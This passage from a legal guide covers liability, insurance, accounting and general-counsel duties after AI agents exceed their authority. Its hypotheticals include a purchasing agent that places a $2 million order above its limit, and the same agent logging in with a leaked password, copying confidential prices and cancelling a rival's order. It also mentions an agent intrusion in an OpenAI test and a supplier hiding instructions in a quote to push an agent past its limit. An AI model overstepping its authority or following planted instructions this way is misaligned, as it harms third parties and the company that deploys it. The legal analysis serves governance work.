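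In June 2026 the judge denied most of Workday's latest motion to dismiss the case. Applicants outside California can bring claims under California's employment law because they allege that the screening took place there, as lawyers explain on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

These rulings assume that what the plaintiffs allege is true. Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminated, and Workday denies it. The theory may not extend far beyond discrimination law, because US discrimination statutes expressly include an employer's agents and most other laws don't. The case doesn't involve a scope breach, since the software was doing the job employers bought it for. Still, it gives providers reason to worry about making decisions that customers used to make themselves.

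Elsewhere, responsibility tends to be divided between provider and deployer according to what each controls. The provider trains the model and sets its default safeguards, while the deployer chooses the agent's task, permissions and monitoring. If a provider's update makes an agent ignore approval limits, a jury might put most of the blame on the provider. It would probably blame the deployer if the limit existed only in the instructions.

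**The contract often matters more than fault.** Suppliers' standard terms commonly cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. Under such a cap, a company that pays $100,000 a year for an agent that causes a $2 million loss can recover at most 5% of it, even if the supplier was entirely to blame. Many suppliers also promise to cover certain claims by outsiders, which is called an indemnity. These indemnities usually concern copyright and often lapse if the customer ignored the documentation or changed the product.

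A large customer can try to negotiate a higher liability cap for unauthorised transactions and intrusions, an indemnity for harm from unannounced model updates, and access to logs after an incident. A small customer will probably have to accept the standard terms and limit its losses by restricting what the agent can do. Either way, the cap binds only the two parties to the contract. A third party can sue the provider for the full loss, or sue the deployer, leaving the deployer to recover what it can from the provider.

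### What insurers will pay for

Most business insurance policies predate AI agents and don't mention them, so cover depends on words written for other risks. A cyber policy may require a security failure or unauthorised access, so it might not cover losses caused by an agent that used its own valid account. Crime insurance often covers theft by employees and fraud by outsiders, but an agent's mistaken payment is neither. General liability insurance covers injury and property damage, but usually not financial loss that occurs without either.

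Some insurers now explicitly exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies. Depending on the wording, it could remove cover for a shareholder suit that merely alleges poor supervision of AI. Before each renewal, boards should ask the company's broker to compare the policy wording with what the company's AI agents do.

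Munich Re and the specialist firm Armilla sell insurance for AI that performs badly or causes losses. A buyer should check whether the policy covers an agent that exceeds its authority or only one that gives wrong answers, and whether the policy requires controls that it doesn't have.

### A $2 million order

Suppose the kitchen company has since raised the purchasing agent's limit to $50,000 an order and given it a login to each supplier's system. The company's payment software blocks larger payments but doesn't restrict orders, which can bind the company weeks before an invoice arrives.

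A steel supplier offers 12% off for a year's supply. The agent, which is instructed to cut costs, places a $2 million order. To stay within the quarter's budget, it also cancels the purchase of some thermostats. The company notices three days later and tells the steel supplier that it will not honour the order.

**The supplier** says that the order came through the company's own account, and that the company had paid for 60 earlier orders from the same agent. The company replies that none of them exceeded $40,000. An order 50 times larger should have made a careful supplier pick up the phone. A court could reasonably go either way, and small changes in the facts would decide it:

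| If, in addition... | The supplier's claim |
|---|---|
| The supplier had a letter stating the $50,000 limit | Probably fails |
| The company had honoured several orders far above the limit | Becomes much stronger |
| The supplier called, and the purchasing manager confirmed the order | Probably succeeds, because the manager appeared to have authority |
| The company accepted the steel and used it | Succeeds for the steel it accepted |
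| A criminal had hijacked the agent | May fail, unless the company was careless with the login |
| The supplier hid instructions in its quote to push the agent over its limit | Fails, and the company may have a claim of its own |

Even a supplier that wins may not get $2 million. If it can sell the steel to somebody else for $1.85 million, US sales law would normally give it the $150,000 difference plus its costs, less whatever it saved. It could claim the full price if it had already cut the steel into oven panels that nobody else wants. The company may therefore have avoided paying most of the $2 million by cancelling within three days.

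**A customer**, a hotel chain, receives $1.5 million worth of ovens six weeks late because of the missing thermostats. Its contract sets damages at 1% of the price for each week of delay, so the company owes it $90,000. The hotel chain doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and a clause excusing events beyond the company's control is unlikely to cover the company's own agent. Without the weekly rate, the hotel chain would have to prove what the delay cost it and that the loss was foreseeable. A guest injured because of a faulty replacement part could also bring a negligence or product liability claim.

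**The shareholders** have the weakest claim. One unexpected order is not evidence of bad faith by the directors, so a derivative suit would probably fail unless the board had ignored similar orders. Investors could sue the company for fraud if it had told them no agent could commit more than $50,000 while its executives knew this was untrue. They would also have to show that the statement mattered to investors and that they lost money when the truth came out, which is difficult with a $2 million order at a company of this size.

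The company will then try to recover some of the cost from others, but the provider's liability cap limits any payment to a year's fees, and liability insurance rarely covers the price of goods that the insured company ordered. Nearly all the loss stays with the company, which could have avoided it by setting the ordering account to reject any order above $50,000.

### Should liability be strict?

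Senator Josh Hawley wants developers to pay for the damage their agents do, and told the September hearing, "if you break it, you pay for it." Under strict liability, a victim would not have to prove that the company had been careless. One precedent is the old rule that whoever keeps a wild animal pays for the damage if it escapes. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to the owner of a tiger with no lock on its cage, though he wasn't sure the comparison fitted. His example is closer to negligence because the owner was careless in leaving the cage unlocked, while under the old rule the owner would be liable even with a good lock.

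The best reason for strict liability is that victims can't see how a company built or supervised its agent. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and could not have negotiated a contract about it. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to ask whether a risky test is worth running at all, because it must pay for every intrusion. If the law required only reasonable care, a company that took such care could run the test as often as it liked.

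Ferguson thinks new laws are premature until product liability and consumer protection law have proved inadequate. Existing contract law partly supports him, since a company can owe $2 million without having been careless. Strict liability could also make companies pay for harm that no sensible precaution would have prevented. Blycha and colleagues consider the question open and warn that companies may avoid using agents if they can't manage or insure against that risk.

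Hawley's own bill would not impose strict liability, so a careful company would still have a defence. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he proposed with Senator Chris Murphy, would extend the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would be liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. The bill would mainly close the gap that Bailey and Ohm describe, in which nobody may be criminally liable when an agent carries out an intrusion that would be a crime for an employee.

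Existing law seems good enough for most unauthorised orders and payments, where the parties can set limits and prices in advance. The case for strict liability is much stronger when an agent breaks into a stranger's systems, because negligence law may not cover the stranger's financial losses and hacking law may require an intent that nobody had. The October panel on rogue agents discussed a possible solution to the insurance problem, a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Under that act, US nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance will pay.

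## What must the general counsel do, and where do the role's duties conflict?

After a serious scope breach, the general counsel has to preserve evidence, make sure the company meets its legal deadlines and tell the board what the incident might cost, often before anyone knows exactly what the agent did. The job is much harder if the general counsel approved the agent or knew of earlier problems, because they may then also be a witness.

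Suppose the kitchen company's purchasing agent is running again after its reset. On 16 March, a motor supplier's salesman accidentally pastes a password into a quote. The agent's new restrictions don't block the supplier's ordering system, because it is on the same website as the catalogue, and logging in doesn't require a code from a phone. The agent logs in, copies the prices that 60 other customers pay, and cancels a rival's order to free up motors. The supplier calls the next morning.

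### The first day

The general counsel first sends staff a written order, called a litigation hold in the US, to keep all relevant records. US law requires a company to preserve evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If the company deliberately destroys electronic evidence, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to the company.

The order should cover everything the investigators will need, including staff emails and chat messages about the agent. It also has to stop anything that deletes records automatically. At the kitchen company, that includes the storage agent, which removes duplicate files and might well remove a copy of the purchasing agent's logs. The general counsel also needs to send the same request to the model's provider.

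Preserving evidence doesn't have to delay repairs. When OpenAI took its compromised software service offline on 5 July 2026, it kept the service's storage. Later that month, it removed files that its agents had left on an outside platform, but preserved them first.

The general counsel also hires outside lawyers and technical experts that day, and lists every legal and contractual deadline that might apply. For each one, the list should give the event that starts it, the person who decides whether it applies, and any missing facts. The supplier knows about the login but may not know about the copied prices, so somebody should tell it.

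### Correcting what the company has said

In the first week, the general counsel should look for public statements that the incident has made doubtful, such as a claim in the annual report that the company's agents cannot use another company's systems without a person's approval. US securities law generally requires a company to correct a statement that was false when made, if the error is material and investors may still be relying on the statement. Courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when made.

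The search should go beyond investor documents. A salesperson may have made the same promise in a customer's security questionnaire, and it may also appear on the website.

Companies are likely to have more of these statements to check. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) reports that the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended in December 2025 that companies disclose how they define AI and how their boards oversee its deployment. Akin also advises boards to ask whether the disclosure committee has properly evaluated the company's statements about AI.

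### Estimating the cost

The board needs an estimate of the possible cost within about a week, even though much of it will be guesswork. Because a single total would hide that uncertainty, the general counsel should set out each claim separately, with its likelihood, a range of amounts and the facts that could change them. The figures below are invented.

| Possible claim | Likelihood | Amount | Missing facts |
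|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's investigation and repairs | About 90% | $300,000 to $500,000 | How long the agent had access, and what the supplier's experts will charge |
| The rival's losses from the cancelled order | About 25% | $1 million to $6 million | Whether the supplier can still deliver in time, and whether the rival can sue a company it has no contract with |
| Claims by customers whose prices the agent copied | About 5% | No estimate yet | Whether anyone at the kitchen company used the prices |
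| Action by a regulator or prosecutor | Unknown | No estimate yet | Whether any authority will investigate, and under which law |

On the rival's claim, the company will almost certainly pay either nothing or at least $1 million. Multiplying the $3.5 million by its 25% likelihood gives $875,000, which is a poor guide to how much cash the company needs.

Two totals would help the board more. The company owes $300,000 to $500,000 if only the supplier is paid, and up to $6.5 million if the rival also wins in full. The general counsel should tell the board plainly that neither total includes the company's own legal fees, the customers' claims or anything a regulator might demand.

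### What goes into the accounts

The finance chief decides how to account for these claims, relying heavily on the general counsel's view of how likely they are. US accounting rules divide possible losses from past events into three groups:

- If a loss is **probable** and the company can reasonably estimate it, the company records it. If no figure in the range is better than the others, it records the lowest.
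- If a loss is **reasonably possible**, or is probable but the company can't estimate it, the company describes it in the notes to the accounts. It gives an estimate or range there, or explains that it can't make one.
- If a loss is **remote**, the company usually doesn't have to do either.

The rules don't give percentages for these terms or require companies to report immaterial items. The kitchen company would record $300,000 for the supplier's costs in the quarter ending 31 March. International standards treat a loss as probable when it is more likely than not, and normally use the middle of such a range, so a company following them would record $400,000.

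The rival's claim is reasonably possible, so the company records nothing for it. But $6 million is above the $4 million materiality threshold, so it probably has to describe the claim in the notes. If the rival hasn't complained yet, the company needs to disclose the matter only if the rival will probably make a claim and has a reasonable chance of winning. A complaint is likely because the supplier will have to explain what happened to the order.

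The accounts would therefore show a $300,000 loss when the company might have to pay more than 20 times as much. This follows the rules, but directors shouldn't use the recorded figure as their estimate of the risk.

The general counsel should update the estimate whenever important new facts emerge, and at least before the company publishes each set of accounts. If the supplier sends a final bill for $420,000 in April, before the first-quarter accounts are published, the company should use that figure in them. If the bill arrives in June, it adds $120,000 to the second quarter's costs. If the supplier has delivered the rival's motors only four days late, the rival's claim may shrink to almost nothing.

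Lawyers often dislike putting such estimates in writing, because an opponent who sees them may treat the top figure as an opening offer. Sharing a legal opinion with the external auditor can also end its protection as confidential legal advice, although many US courts still protect material prepared for litigation. These are good reasons to be careful, but they don't justify a general counsel telling the board every quarter that no estimate is possible.

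### What legal privilege protects

US law gives a company two main protections against disclosure. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The work-product rule covers material prepared because of expected litigation, but a court can sometimes override that protection.

The leading case on attorney-client privilege for companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976, accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had paid government officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel, Gerard Thomas, and outside lawyers investigated by sending questionnaires to managers abroad and interviewing 86 employees. Upjohn then reported some of the payments to the SEC, and the tax authority demanded the questionnaires and interview notes.

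A lower court had limited the privilege to senior people who could act on the lawyers' advice, partly because it feared that a broader privilege would create a "zone of silence" around companies. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior employees can get a company into serious legal trouble, and the company's lawyers need to hear what those employees know. The Court also gave strong protection to Thomas's notes, because they showed what a lawyer thought was important.

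The privilege doesn't cover the facts. The tax authority could still question Upjohn's employees, and it had already interviewed about 25 of them. If an engineer tells the kitchen company's general counsel that nobody tested the agent's website restrictions, an opponent can't demand a record of that conversation, but it can ask the engineer under oath whether anyone tested them. It can also demand the agent's logs, because sending an existing business record to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged.

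The privilege belongs to the company, which can later give an employee's statements to prosecutors. Lawyers therefore normally begin interviews with an "Upjohn warning" that they represent only the company. The warning is fair to employees but may make some less frank.

### Why Capital One had to hand over its report

In 2019, a breach at the bank Capital One exposed the data of 106 million applicants, according to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute*. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant for incident response. After the breach, it hired the law firm Debevoise, and the three signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would work at the lawyers' direction and send them its report.

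Customers sued and asked for the report. In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over. The bank clearly expected lawsuits when Mandiant began work, but to withhold the report it also had to show that the report would have been substantially different without that prospect. It failed to show this because the new agreement covered almost the same services as the old one.

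Other details suggested that the report had a business purpose. Capital One first paid for it from a retainer it had classed as a "business critical" expense, then from its cybersecurity budget, and only later relabelled the cybersecurity payments as legal costs. The report went to about 50 employees, the board, four regulators and the bank's accountant. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* notes that an earlier order in the case had accepted that sharing a report doesn't necessarily give up its protection. But the order had treated this wide circulation as evidence of why the bank wanted the report.

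The ruling concerned only work product and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. It is still a serious problem for a company that promises to investigate every agent incident and then claims its investigation was only for litigation.

### One report to share and one to keep private

Capital One complained that the ruling would discourage companies from keeping a security firm on retainer. The court replied that companies could use different firms, different scopes of work or different teams. It also discussed an earlier case in which the retailer Target had run two investigations. The judge in that case examined the disputed documents and protected much of the work done for Target's lawyers.

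For a serious agent incident, the general counsel can set up two separate pieces of work:

| | Factual report | Legal analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find the causes and prevent a repeat | Advise the company on claims and legal duties |
| Who prepares it | Internal audit, or the company's usual security firm | Outside lawyers, helped by separate experts if necessary |
| What it contains | Timeline, approvals, causes and fixes | Possible violations, defences and likely costs |
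| Who receives it | The board, staff making repairs, auditors, regulators and affected firms | The general counsel and the directors who need the advice |
| Whether an opponent can get it | Probably | Probably not |

OpenAI divided its response to the Hugging Face attack in a similar way. Experts assisted its outside lawyers, while METR and Redwood conducted a separate review. Legal privilege evidently didn't prevent a detailed public account.

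Running two investigations costs more, and staff may have to answer the same questions twice. The reports may also disagree, which would help an opposing party. For a small error, such as a $90 refund that should have been $50, a short factual note is enough.

Keeping everything private can do more harm, because the people who need the lessons may never see them. The Capital One ruling quotes an earlier decision that protected a Mandiant report for Experian, the credit-reporting company, partly because the full report had not gone to Experian's own incident response team. A company that follows this example too closely could protect its report from opponents by withholding it from the engineers who have to fix the problem, and other firms using the same agent would learn even less.

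The factual report should state the causes of an incident frankly and leave the question of whether anyone broke the law to the lawyers. There is a good argument for keeping the causes privileged, since the Supreme Court thought companies would investigate less thoroughly without privilege, and a written conclusion that managers ignored a warning can hurt a company more in court than the logs behind it. But an opponent can usually get the logs anyway, so hiding the causes protects the company less than it may expect.

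### When a lawyer must go to the audit committee

The SEC's rules on lawyers' professional conduct, known as Part 205, require the general counsel of a US listed company to go to the audit committee with evidence that the company is breaking the law if the chief executive does nothing about it. The rules also apply to other lawyers who advise the company on SEC filings or represent it before the agency.

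The duty begins when a lawyer becomes aware of credible evidence that would make it unreasonable for a competent lawyer not to think a "material violation" reasonably likely. This means a material breach of securities law, of fiduciary duty or of a similar US law. The procedure has several steps:

1. The lawyer promptly reports the evidence to the general counsel, or to both the general counsel and the chief executive.
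2. The general counsel arranges an appropriate inquiry. Unless there is reason to believe that no violation has occurred or is about to, the general counsel must take all reasonable steps to get the company to respond properly.
3. If the lawyer doesn't receive an appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer must report to the audit committee. A company without one uses another independent committee or the full board.
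4. If reporting to the general counsel and chief executive would be futile, the lawyer may go straight to the committee.

An AI agent's scope breach doesn't automatically start this process. The rules cover violations by a company's "agent", but that legal term probably doesn't include software. People's response to the breach is more likely to start it. Executives who insist on repeating the statement that agents can't enter other companies' systems could be committing a material violation of securities law. The SEC's definition of a breach of fiduciary duty also includes "abdication of duty", which might cover directors who knowingly let the intrusions continue.

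When an outside lawyer is hired to investigate, the general counsel must pass the findings on to the board unless both lawyers reasonably believe that there was no violation. If the general counsel passes them on, the outside lawyer doesn't have to go to the committee separately.

Companies can instead create a special legal compliance committee to receive these reports, and the audit committee can serve as that committee. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Renews Lawyer Violation Reporting Mandate*, the SEC put the number of companies that have done so at about 346 of the 11,484 covered by the rules.

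A lawyer who believes the company fired them for reporting evidence may tell the board. These rules mostly don't cover private companies, but state professional rules often require a lawyer to report a serious violation to a higher authority in the company.

### If the general counsel saw the warnings

Officers of Delaware corporations also have a duty of oversight. The Delaware Court of Chancery established this in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), a suit against David Fairhurst, McDonald's former head of human resources. Shareholders alleged that Fairhurst had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself.

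The court held that officers must make a good-faith effort to set up reporting systems within their own areas, and must address red flags there or report them upwards. An officer may also have to report an especially serious red flag outside their own area. Officers, like directors, breach this duty only if they act in bad faith.

The opinion also describes what McDonald's general counsel, Jerry Krulewitch, did in 2019. He wrote to a board committee in January about harassment complaints and a strike in ten cities, briefed the full board in May, and helped write a memorandum for the committee in June on what the company was doing. The case wasn't about Krulewitch, but his actions are a good example of reporting a problem to the board and following up.

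The court established the duty but did not make Fairhurst pay damages. It dismissed the whole suit on 1 March 2023, five weeks after announcing the duty, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports. The board normally controls claims against officers, just as it controls claims against directors. The Boeing dismissal of August 2026 also covered officers, as Larkin and colleagues note.

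Officers have less protection once a company fails, because whoever takes over its claims can sue them without the board's approval. In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (2025), the administrator of a bankruptcy plan sued former directors and officers of the drug maker Teligent. The court let claims proceed against the chief executive and chief scientific officer, who had allegedly failed to tell the board about known problems complying with drug regulations. It dismissed the claims against the chief financial officer because such compliance was outside that job, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*.

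At the kitchen company, the general counsel heard about the purchasing agent's first attempt to use a supplier's password. The attempt may have been illegal, so it was clearly within the general counsel's area. The second incident is probably not evidence of bad faith if the general counsel told the committee's chair about the first and checked that the reset took place, or if the general counsel too readily believed the head of purchasing's assurance that everything was fixed. But a court could infer bad faith if the general counsel knew that nobody had tested the new restrictions and removed that fact from the committee's papers.

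Meson argues that approving a vendor's contract doesn't meet this duty unless the general counsel also supervises what the vendor does. This is sensible advice, but it overstates the general counsel's liability, because leaving that supervision to the security chief isn't bad faith.

A general counsel can be liable to the company for carelessness in situations where a director would be protected. In the Teligent case, the court said that officers can't be liable for failed oversight through gross negligence, according to Potter Anderson's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner et al*. But giving the board reckless legal advice is more than a failure of oversight. Since 2022, Delaware has let companies' charters excuse senior officers from damages for carelessness, but not when the company sues them or shareholders sue on its behalf.

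### Three conflicts of interest

If the general counsel approved the agent, the investigation has to cover what they knew at the time and whether anyone raised objections. Even an honest lawyer will find it hard to judge their own decision fairly. Under most states' professional rules, a lawyer whose personal interests could seriously limit their advice can continue only if they can still advise competently and the client agrees. Here the client is the company, and its agreement should come from independent directors, since the chief executive may also have wanted the agent.

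A general counsel who told the board that the agent was safe to use has a much larger conflict than one who checked only the supplier's liability clause. Both should disclose the conflict on the first day, before choosing the outside lawyers.

When the general counsel also runs compliance, the same person advises on whether the company broke the law and runs the programme meant to prevent it. The combined role may also widen the general counsel's duty of oversight. *Potentially Unfinished Leadership Business from the McDonald's Decisions* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that the court in the McDonald's case noted that a chief compliance officer is likely to have company-wide responsibilities.

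Having the general counsel run compliance also makes privilege less certain. US courts generally ask whether legal advice was the main purpose of a communication, so they may treat a lawyer's email about staff training as ordinary compliance work, which isn't privileged. But small companies often can't afford two people, and one person doing both jobs may notice connections that two would miss. A company that combines the jobs can ask somebody else, perhaps internal audit, to review the compliance programme after an incident.

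**The general counsel may report to an executive under review.** For example, a chief executive who pushed for the agent may also set the general counsel's pay. In that case, the general counsel should report to the committee's chair on the incident, and any change to the general counsel's pay or employment should need the committee's approval until the review ends. This arrangement costs the company almost nothing, though no general US rule requires it.

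### Should the committee hire its own lawyers?

The audit committee should use its power to hire its own lawyers in any of these situations:

- The review may have to criticise the general counsel or the chief executive.
- The general counsel received earlier warnings about the same problem.
- Directors may be sued over what they knew.
- The general counsel and the committee disagree about whether the company broke the law or must disclose something.

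The firm should have no significant recent work for the company's management, and shouldn't depend on the general counsel for next year's business.

Keeping the work in-house is often better when these problems are absent. Most agent incidents are too small to justify a second firm, and the general counsel already knows the systems and contracts and can start within minutes. Staff may speak more openly to someone they know, and two sets of lawyers can delay decisions when deadlines are close. A general counsel who had held the job for 20 years led the *Upjohn* investigation, and the SEC's rules allow a legal compliance committee to have either the company's chief lawyer or outside lawyers investigate.

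Even in a serious case, the committee doesn't have to replace the general counsel entirely. At the kitchen company, it could ask outside lawyers to investigate only what the general counsel and chief executive did after the agent's first attempt to use a password. The general counsel would still handle the litigation hold, the deadlines and the supplier's claim, but wouldn't supervise the outside lawyers or edit their report.
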